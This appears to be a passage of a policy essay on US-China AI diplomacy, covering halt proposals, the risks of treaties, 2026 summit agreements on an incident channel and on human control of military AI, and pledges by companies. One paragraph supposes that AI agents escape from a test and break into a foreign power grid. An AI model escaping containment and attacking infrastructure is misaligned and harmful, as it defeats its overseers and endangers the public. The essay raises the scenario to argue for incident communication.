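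The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It is a public appeal and includes no rules for carrying out the ban. Requiring public support answers the objection that a government would be gambling with the lives of people who had not consented. Requiring scientific consensus does not settle whether a one percent risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because scientists might disagree about whether a system with that risk counts as safe.

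| Proposal | Who must agree | What it limits | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | The United States and China first, then other states | Large training runs, chips and some research | Researchers have good reason to think work can resume safely |
| AI 2040: Plan A | The United States and China | The pace and risk of AI development | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| MacAskill's convention | The United States first, then the invited states | The most advanced development, for about a month | The states negotiate rules, or the pause expires |
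| Statement on Superintelligence | Unspecified | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |

### The case against waiting by treaty

Many critics think no such treaty will happen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that neither country wants to freeze the contest because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. A government with a comfortable lead might accept a freeze, but its rival would then be agreeing to stay behind. Still, these forecasts reflect present politics, which a serious accident could change quickly.

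A treaty could also give an advantage to whoever cheats. Because American AI workers talk to journalists and testify before legislators, a secret Chinese project might stay hidden longer than an American one, and the same rules would then give China more room to cheat. Strict limits make cheating more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips adds only one percent to the world's supply if lawful projects use ten million, but it could give its owner a decisive lead if nearly all other chips have been destroyed under the treaty. Letting lawful projects continue more slowly would protect better against cheats, though it would bring everyone closer to the dangerous technology.

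Some critics worry more about a treaty that succeeds than one that fails. An authority able to stop AI work anywhere could decide who benefits from AI, or could keep the ban after the danger had passed. Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Time limits and regular votes on renewal would help, but both sides would prepare for a fixed end date, and the race might then resume at a much more dangerous speed. If companies kept making chips during the halt and the world's stock doubled twice, a project could be four times as large when the halt ended.

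Supporters can reply that a treaty doesn't have to be perfect to be better than a race. This argument is strong if both governments fear ruin far more than defeat. But a government that thinks ruin and defeat are equally bad, and puts the risk of ruin at one percent, would need to trust its rival almost completely before agreeing to wait. Today's verification methods can't provide that much trust.

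### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments held the first one in September as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

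After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments published texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both passages describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, but neither limits what anyone may build or deploy. The White House version promises the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese version has "in November". The White House also calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese version keeps the term AI.

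InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House had not yet given a starting date for the channel or explained which incidents would justify using it and what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, perhaps when an AI agent broke into computers in the other country.

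Such a channel could be useful even without a halt. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack. A prompt and believable explanation sent through the channel could prevent retaliation. If the two countries later had a treaty, the same channel could help them investigate false alarms.

A channel between governments would work only if both sides responded. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on an agreement under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last when both sides see a practical benefit. But China suspended the maritime meetings in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed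 only in 2024.

### The November meeting

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would have been a small step towards judging each other's risk estimates. After the meeting, he announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

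No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi spoke more generally, telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because an inspector who watched an officer press a button could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or simply followed the machine. There is a precedent for the agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

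Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, when he said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a marked change, because he had long argued that regulation would help China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In Shenzhen, Trump had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is hard to reconcile with allowing inspectors into American data centres.

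None of these steps penalizes deploying first or makes waiting safer. In a prisoner's dilemma they would not change either government's best choice, but in a trust game talk alone can. In the earlier trust game with D at 200, meetings that raised China's confidence in American restraint from 45 to 55 percent would make waiting China's best choice, even without inspections. But promises alone may not raise confidence that far, since a government that planned to race would make them too.

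### Pledges by companies and scientists

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed along with the heads of the six companies, covers internal controls, a committee of each company's board, and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If the auditors' reports became public, a bad one might still drive away a company's customers or investors, so the accord could change incentives slightly. It gives China no right to see the reports and doesn't limit what the US government may deploy. It would help a future treaty mainly by giving the United States a dependable way to learn of its companies' accidents, which it needs before it can report them to another country.

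Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies would then coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could notice a dangerous internal deployment weeks before the public did, which addresses one of the hardest problems in detection. But only the second and third steps could make it less profitable to go first, and both depend on rivals joining.

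In their open letter that month, the computer scientists asked for international work on the missing tools. This work would shorten the time needed to detect cheating, so a government that later wanted to wait would have less reason to fear that its rival was only pretending to wait. Neither country would have to commit to waiting in order to take part.
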